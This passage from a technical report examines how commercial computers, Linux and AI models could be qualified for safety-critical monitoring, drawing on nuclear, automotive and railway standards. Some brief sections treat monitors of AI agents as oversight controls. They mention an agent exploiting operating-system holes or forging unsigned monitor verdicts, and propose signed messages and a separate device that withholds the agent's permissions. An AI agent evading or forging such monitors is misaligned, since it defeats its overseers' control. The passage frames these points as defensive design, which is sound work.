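A buyer can now use another organization's certificate instead of surveying a digital product's supplier itself. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, a regulatory guide issued in November 2022, endorses a method that relies on safety integrity level (SIL) certificates under IEC 61508. NRC staff had watched an American accreditation body assess exida, a certification company, and had concluded that SIL certification has many parallels to Appendix B, the NRC's quality assurance requirements.

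The certificate covers only dependability. In the version that the NRC staff presented to the agency's advisory committee in September 2022, the buyer still had to check with the certifier that the certificate was genuine and current. Someone also had to observe the certifier's work every three years. Several buyers could share that observation, but each remained responsible for its adequacy. The buyer also had to verify the device's physical and performance characteristics itself and keep the device within the conditions in its safety manual.

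This helps most with products such as industrial safety controllers, whose makers already pay for certification. The owner of an ordinary server has no SIL certificate to submit, so they have to do the survey or find other evidence.

#### A relay that changed without a new number

Dedication can fail when a product changes without the buyer's knowledge. NRC's *Potentially Unqualified Component in Certain Allen Bradley Timing Relays* (2015) describes a timing relay in which the manufacturer replaced an obsolete chip with a programmable logic device in 2009 or 2010. The relay kept its part number and appearance, and its data sheet still described it as "solid state", which implied that it contained no digital device.

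AZZ/NLI, a company that dedicated these relays for nuclear plants, kept testing voltages, insulation, delay settings and dimensions, but added no tests for the new component. It reported the problem in 2015 and named ten American plants that might be affected. In later interference tests, one set of contacts chattered (opened and closed rapidly) when the testers fed signals between 2.6 and 20.3 MHz into the power lines. Winding the input wires three times through a ferrite core stopped the chatter. The company did not have enough information to say whether the relays had created a substantial safety hazard.

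Although a relay is a simple device with a narrow function, the change went unnoticed for about five years. Customers of a cloud service are in a worse position to notice changes, because the provider may move their software to a different type of processor, or update the layer beneath the operating system, without delivering anything they can inspect.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, argues in 2026 slides on the NRC website that dedication is "failing in practice". It cites a 2025 NRC notice, in which it finds repeated cases of unidentified critical characteristics, missing documents and uncontrolled digital devices inside other equipment. It blames the purchase of items built to unknown requirements, not the quality of commercial manufacturing. The institute wants the NRC to loosen Appendix B, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but anyone dedicating a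 computer for an AI monitor would have to avoid the faults it lists.

The rules may soon move closer to this view. The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal includes a new Appendix T, an alternative to Appendix B that would match the quality requirements to a component's effect on risk. According to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), an article by a law firm, it would also relax or remove NRC oversight of suppliers on the same basis. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the date for the final rule, which is later than the November 2026 deadline in the president's order. Appendix T could make it cheaper to buy a computer for a minor monitor, but a monitor that an owner relies on heavily would have a larger effect on risk and would presumably face stricter requirements.

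### How many hours of good service are enough

IEC 61508's own method of crediting experience, called "proven in use", applies to an element with a restricted and specified function. The owner must document enough operating experience with one specific configuration to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the intended SIL. The earlier conditions of use must match the new ones, or analysis and tests must cover the differences.

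Statistics set a minimum for the amount of experience. Suppose a computer fails dangerously at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is:

chance of no failure = exp(−p × T)

To claim at 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, the owner needs a record so long that a computer with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

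T = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, T is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 machines running continuously for a year without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs, the claim can still be made, but the requirement rises to about 4.7 ÷ p. The table gives the results of both formulas for the least demanding rate in each SIL.

| SIL | Rate to stay below, per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Machines running for one year | Hours needed with one failure |
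|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 47 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 470 million |

A popular commercial computer can reach these numbers. A cloud company with a million identical servers accumulates 30 million operating hours in 30 hours. This is the best argument for commercial hardware, because a specialised safety computer may never sell enough units to do the same.

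It is hard to know that nothing failed, because silent data corruption, unlike a crash, leaves no trace. If users notice and report only half of the dangerous failures, the owner needs twice as many hours without a reported failure to support the same claim. If users notice none of them, a record without reported failures is not evidence for the claim, however long it is.

Hours are also the wrong unit for a monitor's judgement, which matters only when something dangerous happens. Suppose 3,400 plants run the same monitor for a year, and each has an average of one emergency every ten years. The computers run for about 30 million hours, but the model handles only about 340 emergencies. If it catches all of them, the record supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of just under 0.01. The same year of operation can therefore support a failure rate at the edge of SIL 3 for the computers,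 but only a PFD at the edge of SIL 2 for the model, and even the SIL 2 figure assumes that the emergencies were independent and representative. The world has only about 400 power reactors, so if all of them installed the monitor, they would need about eight years to gain this experience.

### What updates do to the record

A product's field record applies to a new installation only if the product and its conditions of use are unchanged, and with software both can change.

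The formula above assumes that failures arise at a steady rate. That is reasonable for random hardware faults in parts that have not yet begun to wear out, but a systematic fault appears only as often as the conditions of use trigger it. Suppose a program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number and stops raising alarms when the counter overflows after 49.7 days. If every owner restarts the machine once a month to install updates, the fleet can run for 30 million hours without this failure. If an operator then leaves the same program running for two months, it will stop raising alarms on day 50.

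Updates change the product as well. If a developer replaces the monitor's software every four weeks, each version runs for only 672 hours per machine. To show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour in that time, about 45,000 machines would have to run the version without such a failure. Showing SIL 1 would take about 450 machines. In either case, the evidence would be complete just as the version was replaced. A large data-centre operator could run either number of machines, but a plant owner could not run 45,000.

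After a change, engineers usually analyse what it could affect and retest only those parts. This works for a program divided into modules with few connections between them, but it works badly for a neural network, because retraining can alter every one of its learned numbers and nobody can identify which parts of its behaviour stayed the same.

Testing on recorded events can replace some of the lost experience. If the developer keeps recordings of 300 representative emergencies, it can run a new version through all of them in minutes, which is impossible with a steam test. But the recordings become less reliable as a test with repeated use. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores best on these recordings has partly selected for luck, so the final test needs events that played no part in the choice.

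The owner could also freeze the monitor. A frozen random forest on a computer outside the control network, like the one at Purdue, could build up a valid record over many years if the plant and its sensors do not change much. Freezing is harder to justify in a data centre. An old operating system has known security holes, and an AI agent that writes and runs code might find them. Even a frozen monitor's conditions of use change whenever the company releases an agent that behaves differently from the last, and the existing record then covers only earlier agents.

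### Parts made for an assumed use

The car industry had a related problem, because a chip company designs a processor years before it knows which cars will contain it and so cannot derive safety requirements from any particular car. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, deals with this by letting the supplier develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a set of requirements and conditions, develops the part to meet them, and lists them in a safety manual. The integrator, who builds the part into a product, must confirm that each assumption holds for that product. If one is false, the integrator has to change the design or have the supplier change the part.

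Unlike dedication and proven in use, this approach requires the supplier to work to a safety standard from the start. The evidence that the part suits its actual use comes later.

The evidence needed to qualify an existing product for a particular machine is easy to underestimate. For example, a processor's manual might assume that a separate device will cut the machine's power within 100 milliseconds of a reported fault. This may be simple to arrange in a conveyor. In the walking robot that Ding and colleagues studied, cutting the power would make the robot fall. The processor's certificate would be equally valid in both machines, but only the conveyor's builder could use the processor without a redesign.

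ISO 26262 grades its requirements with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard's level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver or others could avoid it. Engineers often treat ASIL B as comparable to SIL 2, but the two standards set different requirements and have no official conversion. Software with no ASIL is called QM, for quality management.

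### Attempts to qualify Linux

Whether Linux can be qualified matters because most AI monitors run on it. At a conference in December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) presented a plan for a version of Linux that would qualify up to ASIL B and SIL 2, and gave its reasons why the ordinary version does not. The developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, did not write it with safety as a goal, and it has no formal requirements or architecture. It is also large and changes constantly. Version 6.5 has about 37 million lines of code, and developers make about nine changes an hour, or 78,000 a year.

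NVIDIA also estimated the cost of qualifying the kernel by traditional methods. A product typically uses 5 to 10 per cent of the code. Five per cent is 1.8 million lines, and an engineer can qualify about 1,500 lines a year. The work would take 1,200 engineers about a year and cost around $300 million. NVIDIA calls these figures approximations, and it has a commercial reason to make the alternative look expensive. But even if the true cost were a tenth as high, the qualification would soon be out of date, because developers would alter the qualified code about 75 times a week if changes were spread evenly over the kernel.

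The hardest technical problem is that all parts of the kernel share one memory space and have the same privileges. A bug in a network driver could overwrite a monitor's alarm threshold, and the monitor would keep running and reporting that nothing was wrong.

NVIDIA's plan would divide memory into pools by safety grade. The memory management unit, the circuit that controls access to memory, would block code from writing to any pool of a higher grade than its own. The driver could then damage only data of its own grade or lower. Because a kernel bug can also delay a program, independent watchdogs would check that the important programs still run on time. The system would not allocate any more safety-grade memory after startup. These measures would use extra memory and processor time, and some drivers would need changes.

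TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed the concept and found it "in principle able to fulfil the requirements" of ASIL B. However, NVIDIA had not yet done one of the key analyses, which is meant to show that the monitoring is complete, so TÜV SÜD could not check it. The protections had also not yet been shown to work, and no assessor had certified the operating system.

Two other companies have announced results for their own products. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, said in 2025 that exida had certified its in-vehicle Linux to ASIL B as a safety element out of context. Elektrobit, a German maker of car software, has reported a positive assessment by TÜV Nord, another testing company, for a design in which a supervisor outside Linux monitors the kernel's behaviour. Both results come from vendors' announcements, and in each case the integrator still has to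 confirm that the assumptions in the safety manual hold and show that the complete product reaches a safe state in time.

The time available depends on the product. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 36 milliseconds, as NVIDIA points out, so a delay too short to notice in an office can matter on a road. No operating-system supplier can determine the time available for a buyer's product. A certificate for a car's Linux also does not cover the general server version, which has a different configuration and update schedule.

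### NVIDIA's computer for robots

NVIDIA goes further with IGX Thor, an industrial computer for robots and other machines, and with Halos, the safety software and services it sells for its chips. IGX Thor combines a graphics processor that can run large models with hardware that checks it. A "safety island" on the chip has its own processors, memory, power supply and clock. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board also watches for faults and can trigger a response.

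In a product brief of June 2026, NVIDIA claims the following:

| Subject of the claim | Under ISO 26262 | Under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware development process | "Compliant" up to ASIL D | "Compatible" up to SIL 3 |
| Software development process | "Compliant" up to ASIL D | "Compatible" up to SIL 3 |
| Control of random hardware faults, whole chip | Meets ASIL B requirements | "Compatible" up to SIL 2 |
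| Control of random hardware faults, safety island | No separate claim | "Compatible" up to SIL 3 |

"Compatible" is a weaker word than "compliant", and the difference matters to buyers outside the car industry, whose certifiers will usually work from IEC 61508 or a standard based on it. The claims for the development processes are also separate from those for the chip, since a company can follow an ASIL D process and still produce a chip that reaches only ASIL B for random faults, as NVIDIA says of this one.

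NVIDIA supplies customers with a safety manual, a failure analysis and an inspection report written by TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by an American body. A customer can have its system inspected there and take the report to a certification agency, which makes the final decision. NVIDIA has an interest in the success of systems built on its chips, so the agency's independence is important.

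In its launch post, NVIDIA says the chip has more than 22,000 safety mechanisms. What matters is the share of dangerous faults they catch, which cannot be determined from their number alone. NVIDIA provides the application note on using the product for safety only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot easily judge the design. NVIDIA also says it convenes the international work on IEC 61508 and on a new specification for functional safety and AI. It is therefore helping to write the standards that certifiers will apply to its products.

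Buyers can choose between two software versions, which NVIDIA described as in early access at launch. One runs Linux. The other divides the computer into two virtual machines, one running AI applications on Linux and the other running safety-critical functions on QNX, an operating system with a long history in certified products. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building IGX Thor and Halos into its system for detecting people.

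Agility's example shows how much work stays with the integrator. The safety island may detect that the graphics processor has overheated or that a program has stopped responding, but it cannot detect that the model has failed to recognise a kneeling person when the processor is healthy and has run the model correctly. The robot's maker has to measure how often the model fails in this way, decide what the robot should do when a check fails, and show that the robot can do it before reaching anyone. The platform's documents give the maker failure rates to enter for the computer, a figure that was missing for the Siemens robot cell.

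For most existing AI monitors, buying such a computer would mean moving to new hardware and a smaller model. Their owners can instead apply the same idea by keeping the ordinary server and adding a small, trusted device that stops the machine when the server fails to respond correctly.

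## The view that system design can make unqualified hardware safe

Some engineers run safety functions on a commercial computer without giving it any safety credit. They assume the computer will sometimes produce wrong results and design the rest of the system to detect these errors and bring the machine to a safe state. If this works, nobody has to qualify the processor, and the owner can replace it with a newer one without repeating the whole approval.

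Their best example is a railway interlocking, which keeps a signal at red until the points ahead are in the right position and no other train can enter the route. The interlocking at Achau station in Austria has run on commercial computers since November 2020. It has to meet SIL 4, the strictest safety level, because a wrong green signal could cause a collision. Siemens Mobility's *First hardware independent cloud-enabled interlocking in operation* (2020) describes it as the first SIL 4 interlocking approved on such hardware.

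### How the Achau interlocking works

Siemens calls the platform DS3, for Distributed Smart Safe System. *The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (Steffens and Valvoda, 2021) explains its design. Steffens and Valvoda manage the relevant products at Siemens, so this is the developer's account.

The interlocking program runs on two industrial computers with a hardened version of Windows. Control systems rated SIL 2 already used the same kind of computer. Each machine runs four copies of the program, and all eight copies repeat the same cycle every 200 milliseconds:

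1. A safe clock, built in software, starts the cycle.
2. Each copy calculates its outputs, such as a command to turn a signal green.
3. A safe voter compares the outputs.
4. A gateway sends the agreed result to the equipment along the track.

If a copy disagrees with the majority, the platform stops it, restarts it and synchronises it with the others.

Safety requires two copies that agree. Steffens (2024) explains in *Interlocking in the Cloud* that a third copy improves availability because the system can lose one copy and keep running. With only two copies, any disagreement would stop the trains.

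Comparison is powerful when errors are independent. Suppose each of two computers produces a wrong output once in 10,000 hours, at random. A cycle of 200 milliseconds is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ hours, so the rate at which both go wrong in the same cycle is:

rate of double errors = (10⁻⁴)² × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³ per hour

This is nearly 18,000 times below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸, and the two wrong outputs would also have to match.

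#### Keeping the copies from making the same mistake

Identical copies of a program may not fail independently, so DS3 runs them in what Siemens calls "coloured" emulators. These are layers of software that differ in how they test themselves, do arithmetic and manage memory. Each colour arranges the program's data differently in memory. If a bug in Windows overwrote the same addresses in two copies, it would damage different data in each, and their outputs would probably disagree.

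Steffens claims that colouring safely identifies any common-cause failure in the hardware, the operating system or other software on the machine. This claim seems too broad. Early versions of Intel's Pentium processor, for example, divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. Two identical programs on two such chips would have produced the same wrong answer. Colouring would have exposed the error only if the two copies did the division differently enough.

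*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) sets stricter requirements. It presents a tool for placing redundant programs on a set of processor cores. In its model, a checker on the same core as the program it checks can catch systematic faults but not random hardware faults, because a broken core may corrupt both. The checker must run on another core to catch random faults, and on a different type of core to protect against design faults in the core itself. Cores on one circuit card also share power and a clock, so a single fault may affect them all.

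Siemens makes the programs differ instead of requiring different processors. This is cheaper, but the safety case depends heavily on how well the colouring works.

#### What the approval rests on

Siemens moved the interlocking program, which it had developed over more than 30 years, to DS3 without changing it. DS3 was the program's third platform. Engineers ran the existing test cases on the old and new platforms and checked that the program behaved identically. At Achau, they put the new computers beside the old one and swapped the network cables to run tests on the real signals and points.

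On 14 November 2020 the new system started a four-day trial, during which the railway used other operating measures to keep trains safe. The railway began relying fully on the system on 18 November, after an approval process that included an independent assessor.

Steffens reports 100 per cent availability after four years. That is a good result for the railway, but availability only measures how much of the time the system ran, and it can give wrong outputs while running. Four years is also only about 35,000 hours, and a SIL 4 claim based on experience alone would need 300 million. The SIL 4 claim therefore depends on the design and its assessment, and the service record adds little to it.

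The Achau system also depends on software that went through a safety process. The voter, the clock, the gateway and the environment that runs the copies are all safety-relevant, and Siemens needed almost seven years of research and development to put the system into service. Achau is a strong counterexample to the rule that every component must be qualified, but it does not show that an owner can install ordinary software on an ordinary server and claim SIL 4.

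### From one station to a data centre

Siemens advertised the Achau system as "cloud-enabled", although its two computers stood at the station. For data centres, the main evidence comes from studies by Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, and its partners. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, states on its page *Safe Computing Platforms* that the SIL4 Cloud report validated the general feasibility of a certifiable, safe platform in a private cloud. The finding does not extend to rented servers in a public cloud. It also concerns only feasibility, and the programme is still working on a first trackside demonstration in a project called Cloud4Rail.

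*SIL4 Data Center*, by Steffens, Suess and colleagues (2021), summarises a separate study by Siemens and Deutsche Bahn. The study's architecture classes the hardware as not relevant to safety and requires only that it have enough cores, computing power and memory. A layer of safety software above the hardware runs the redundant copies, compares them and protects their messages. The copies can run at different sites, so an earthquake or flood at one does not stop the railway.

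This separation would make updates easier, because the operator could replace a server or install a security patch in the lower layers without reopening the safety approval. But Steffens and colleagues expect validation to take much more effort, since a data centre may combine software from several suppliers. An application would probably need recompiling and revalidating for each supplier's safety layer. Responsibility for integration would also shift from the suppliers to the railway. An AI company that assembled a monitor from a cloud service, an open-source operating system and a purchased model would likewise become responsible for integrating them.

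By 2026 the question had become whether to certify the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. *The virtualisation of safety architectures in Control Command and Signalling* (Ansar and Wissmann, 2026) compared the options for DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs the tracks.

| | Certified virtualisation | Ordinary virtualisation under a safety layer |
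|---|---|---|
| Isolation between programs | Formal separation, fixed share of resources | Weaker, so a failure may spread to other virtual machines |
| Timing | Can have a proven upper limit | No guarantee, so designers must limit and validate delays |
| Evidence | Projects can reuse the supplier's documents | Each project must produce its own |
| Existing railway programs | Need major redesign | Need little work |
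| New approval after a change | Harder, may involve several suppliers | Easier, depends on one component and supplier |
| Main risk | Dependence on the supplier | A complex safety layer that could become a single point of failure |

DB InfraGO plans to pursue the uncertified option for trackside systems, mainly because railway suppliers already have safety layers that tolerate unsafe hardware. Even this option needs one trusted component close to the virtualisation layer to read critical hardware data and pass it directly to the safety layer. Ansar and Wissmann say the safety case must cover this component.

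Their reasoning is less favourable to AI monitors than the choice itself, because most developers of monitors have no existing safety layer to reuse. Ansar and Wissmann suggest that certified virtualisation may suit new suppliers better, since they would not have to build complex protection from scratch.

### Coded processing

A designer can also make a single processor's errors detectable by changing how the program stores numbers. French engineers developed this method, called coded processing, for train control in the 1980s. Steffens and Valvoda mention that DS3's copies use different arithmetic, but they do not say that the platform uses coded processing.

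The program multiplies each number by a fixed constant, A, and stores the result. With A = 11, the numbers 7 and 5 become 77 and 55. Their sum, 132, is a multiple of 11, and dividing it by 11 gives the right answer, 12. If a fault flips one bit and turns 132 into 128, the result is no longer a multiple of 11, and a checker can reject it.

The code catches any single flipped bit in a stored number, because the flip changes the number by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 11. More extensive random corruption has about a 1/A chance of producing a valid multiple. With A = 11, that chance is far too high, so real systems use much larger constants. With A = 65,521, about one random error in 65,000 goes undetected. If the processor makes such an error once in 10,000 hours, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁴ ÷ 65,521, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the SIL 4 range.

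Multiplying by A does not catch every kind of error. If the processor adds 77 to itself by mistake, the result is 154, another multiple of 11. Designers therefore give each variable a signature, B, and add a timestamp, D, that increases with every cycle:

stored value = A × x + B + D

If the signatures are 3 for the first variable and 4 for the second, and the timestamp is 1, the program stores 7 as 77 + 3 + 1 = 81 and 5 as 55 + 4 + 1 = 60. A correct sum must leave a remainder of 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9 when divided by 11.

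| What happens | Stored result | Remainder (should be 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 81 + 60 = 141 | 9 |
| One bit flips in the result | 137 | 5 |
| The processor uses the first number twice | 81 + 81 = 162 | 8 |
| The processor subtracts | 81 − 60 = 21 | 10 |
| The second number is left over from the last cycle | 81 + 59 = 140 | 8 |

The final check should happen outside the processor, since a broken processor might approve its own output. A small separate device can do this check and let the train proceed only while valid codes keep arriving.

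Using signatures and timestamps throughout a program may make it run many times slower than normal. The product of two coded numbers, for instance, contains A twice, so the program has to divide by A and correct the signature. The slowdown is tolerable for a short program that checks a train's speed.

The code also can't detect mistakes in the program. If a programmer wrote 7 + 5 where the railway's rules require 7 + 6, the result would still carry a valid code.

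### Safe messages over an untrusted network

Computers that check each other have to exchange messages, usually over ordinary cables and switches. Engineers treat this network as a "black channel", meaning that they assume it contributes nothing to safety and put all the protection at the two ends.

The sender adds an identifier, a sequence number or timestamp, and a checksum calculated from the content to each message. The receiver rejects a message that comes from the wrong sender, arrives out of order or has the wrong checksum. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the receiver goes to its safe state, so cutting the cable has the same effect as a stop command. In DS3, the distribution program that passes messages between the copies and the voter has no safety role, because the protocol itself protects the messages.

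The rate of undetected errors still depends on how often the network corrupts messages. A 32-bit checksum accepts about one randomly corrupted message in 4.3 billion. If the network corrupts one message an hour, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ wrong messages get through per hour, well below the SIL 4 limit. If it corrupts one message every second, the rate rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets only SIL 2. Designers can use a longer checksum, or stop the system when too many messages fail the check.

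An ordinary checksum does not protect against deliberate forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid one. If an AI agent has access to the network that carries the monitor's verdicts, the monitor needs to sign its messages with a cryptographic key that the agent cannot reach.

### Safety islands and isolated domains

Many products, such as NVIDIA's IGX Thor with its separate safety island, combine a large, unqualified processor with a small, trusted one. The reason is mostly economic. Under IEC 61508, software of different safety levels that runs together must all meet the highest level unless the developer can show that the parts are independent. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite expert estimates that moving software from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double its development cost. A developer saves a lot of money by limiting how much software must meet the higher level.

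The island's own processor often has two cores running in lockstep. Both execute the same instructions, sometimes a few clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares their results. The delay reduces the chance that a brief drop in voltage causes the same error in both.

The island can supervise the large processor by requiring a signal at regular intervals and stopping the machine if the signal comes too early or too late. It can also send a test calculation with a known answer. If it does this ten times a second, it will detect a permanent fault in the tested circuits within about a tenth of a second, plus the time the calculation takes. It will miss a brief fault that corrupts one real result between tests. To catch such a fault, the island needs some way to check the result itself, as the simple monitor does in runtime assurance.

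An isolated execution domain offers similar separation without a second processor. Trusted software gives the safety program its own memory and time slots, and other programs cannot write to that memory or use that time. This protects the safety program from interference by other programs on the same computer, but not from a fault in the processor they share. A separate island with its own clock and power supply protects against more of these faults, but it needs extra hardware and has much less computing power.

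### Applying the pattern to AI monitors

The cheapest parts of the pattern can be applied to AI monitors almost unchanged, and they don't require a qualified graphics processor. An AI company can send the monitor's verdicts as signed messages with sequence numbers, and a small separate device can withhold an agent's permissions unless a fresh verdict arrives. A crashed server, a cut cable or an old message replayed by mistake would then halt the agent.

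Checking the content of the verdict is harder. An interlocking is a small program compared with a modern AI model, so running eight copies of it costs little. Three copies of a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,000 GB of memory. A second copy of the monitor also roughly doubles its running cost, though this may add little to the whole bill. If monitoring takes 5 per cent of a company's computing budget, a second copy adds about 5 per cent to that budget.

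Coding every number in such a model is even less practical. Graphics processors get much of their speed from using numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which leaves little room for a large factor A. They also mostly use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so a correct result would often not be an exact multiple of A.

#### Cheaper checks for neural networks

Researchers have found checks that exploit the structure of neural networks. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying tables of learned numbers by its inputs, and a simple sum can check each multiplication. Suppose a small layer calculates two outputs from the inputs 5 and 6:

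first output = 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16
second output = 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

Before the network goes into service, the developer adds up the learned numbers in each column, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5. The processor then multiplies these sums by the inputs, 5 and 6, to calculate one extra output, 5 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 55, which must equal the sum of the other outputs, 16 + 39. If a fault turns 39 into 47, the sum is 63 instead of 55, and the check detects the fault. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the extra one requires only about 0.02 per cent more multiplications.

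The increase in running time is larger, because the processor also has to add up the outputs and move more data. In 2021, Jack Kosaian and K. V. Rashmi of Carnegie Mellon University reduced it by choosing the faster form of the check for each layer, since some layers keep a graphics processor's arithmetic units busy and others leave them idle while data arrives from memory. Across many networks, this cut the extra running time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with the usual method.

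Another approach limits the damage from a fault instead of detecting it. One flipped bit in a 32-bit floating-point number can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would overwhelm the other values in the network. In 2021, Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman published Ranger, a method that records the normal range of values inside a network and restricts any value outside it. In tests on eight networks, Ranger made them 3 to 50 times more resilient to such faults without reducing their accuracy.

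These gains are useful and add little overhead, but they fall far short of supporting a SIL claim. A developer can't calculate a failure rate from a factor of 3 to 50 without also knowing how often faults occur. The sum check has to tolerate small rounding differences, so it misses small errors. These are usually harmless, but one could change whether the monitor flags an action whose score is close to the alarm threshold.

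#### When healthy copies disagree

The copies that Siemens' voter compares should agree if they are healthy, because the interlocking's rules have one right answer for each set of inputs. Two healthy graphics processors may give slightly different answers from the same model, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once.

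In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, using settings that should always pick the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. When they used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of server load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

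An owner who wants to avoid that can compare only the final scores and allow a small difference. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.70 and the two copies give 0.699 and 0.701. Neither copy is broken, but only one raises an alarm. The cautious rule is to act on an alarm from either copy, which catches more dangerous actions but also produces more false alarms.

#### What happens after a disagreement

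The railway can respond well to a disagreement by keeping the signals at red. A stopped train is a nuisance, but staff can usually move it later under special procedures. Those procedures carry their own risks, so stopping a train involves some risk even on a railway.

An AI agent can often wait too, but the number of checks may be much larger. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and healthy copies of the monitor disagree on one in 10,000, the control layer will needlessly hold back 100 actions a day. The company will need people or another program to review them, and it may be tempted to loosen the rule. A disagreement is worse for the walking robot in Ding and colleagues' study, because its controlled stop has to keep working after a fault.

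#### Copies of one model share its training

Voting and coding protect the calculation but do not correct errors in the model itself. Eight copies of the plant network that classes a slow coolant leak as normal would all make the same wrong classification. Every sum check would pass, and the gateway would deliver the result on time.

Siemens could leave this kind of error out of the work on DS3 because the interlocking program already had its own approval and a long history. The comparison of old and new platforms only had to show that the program still behaved the same way. A developer can test an AI monitor similarly by running the same recorded events on a reference computer and on the commercial server. Matching results would be evidence about the server but not about the leak.

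Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki also exclude design faults that reappear in every version of an application. They say that such faults call for diverse software development, which their tool cannot establish. For an AI monitor, diverse development might mean two models from different teams with different training data. The two models could still make the same mistake if both teams used the same plant simulator and it did not simulate slow leaks. Even in the designs that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's tool optimised, its checks supported only 49 to 62 per cent of the lowest-level claims in the safety arguments.

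## The view that AI layers should get little or no safety credit

Some engineers doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how often a model makes mistakes. They propose running the AI monitor and acting on its alarms, but basing the safety analysis on other safeguards.

Some proponents of this view would give the monitor no credit. Others would allow it a small fixed amount, usually a risk reduction factor of 10. Either way, the owner can keep an unqualified computer, because the safety case depends little or not at all on the monitor.

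### Using AI without making it critical

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology distinguish making an AI safe from using it safely. Large neural networks cannot be formally proven safe, and testing alone cannot give the confidence that a critical safety function needs. To get that confidence, designers would have to restrict the AI, for example to simpler techniques or to outputs that a fixed rule can approve, and each restriction would remove some of the ability that made the AI attractive. Winther and Fredriksen prefer to design the system so that nobody has to prove the AI safe.

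They describe two ways to add an AI controller to an existing plant. In one, the plant already has a control program and an independent shutdown system. The owner adds the AI and a conventional switch, which checks the plant's state in every control cycle and selects either the AI or the old program to run the next one. If the AI behaves badly, the switch returns control to the old program, and if that doesn't help, the shutdown system stops the plant as before. The AI's errors then affect production more than safety. The owner still has to show that neither the AI nor the switch can interfere with the shutdown system.

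The other plant has no separate shutdown system and relied on its control program for safety. The switch and the old program must therefore guarantee safety together, as in runtime assurance, and the owner has to show that the AI cannot disable either. This works only if the plant's state changes slowly enough for the switch to act in time. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the arrangement with the independent shutdown system.

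There is also a commercial reason to leave AI out of the safety analysis. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) expected AI to enter American nuclear plants through equipment with no safety role, such as the systems that turn steam into electricity, because these uses need little or no regulatory approval.

But an AI without a safety role can still affect safety. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give the example of an AI system that reads a turbine's maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, some of those trips also trip the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often. If it has to act twice as often, the accident rate doubles too, even though the protection system itself hasn't changed.

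Winther and Fredriksen's argument also applies better to controllers than to monitors. They say that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety, and their example of smoother cruise control fits that description. An AI monitor, however, exists to catch danger. If it gets no credit for recognising a slow coolant leak that no simple alarm detects, the safety analysis has to rely on equipment that reacts later, such as a shutdown on low coolant level. That is acceptable if the equipment still reacts in time, but otherwise there may be nothing else to rely on.

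### Placing trust in guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated bound. They argue that for critical systems this requires a thorough understanding of how the parts work, which nobody has for a learned model. They therefore propose surrounding the model with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. A guard may contain some AI if a simpler guard monitors it, and the chain ends in conventionally engineered equipment.

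Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of views, from giving the AI no credit in the safety argument to giving it full credit. They concentrate on designs near the no-credit end, but think that practical systems need something from both ends. They also point out that engineers developed very similar methods for using commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems. By that reasoning, an owner can treat both the monitor's operating system and its model as useful parts that the safety argument does not rely on.

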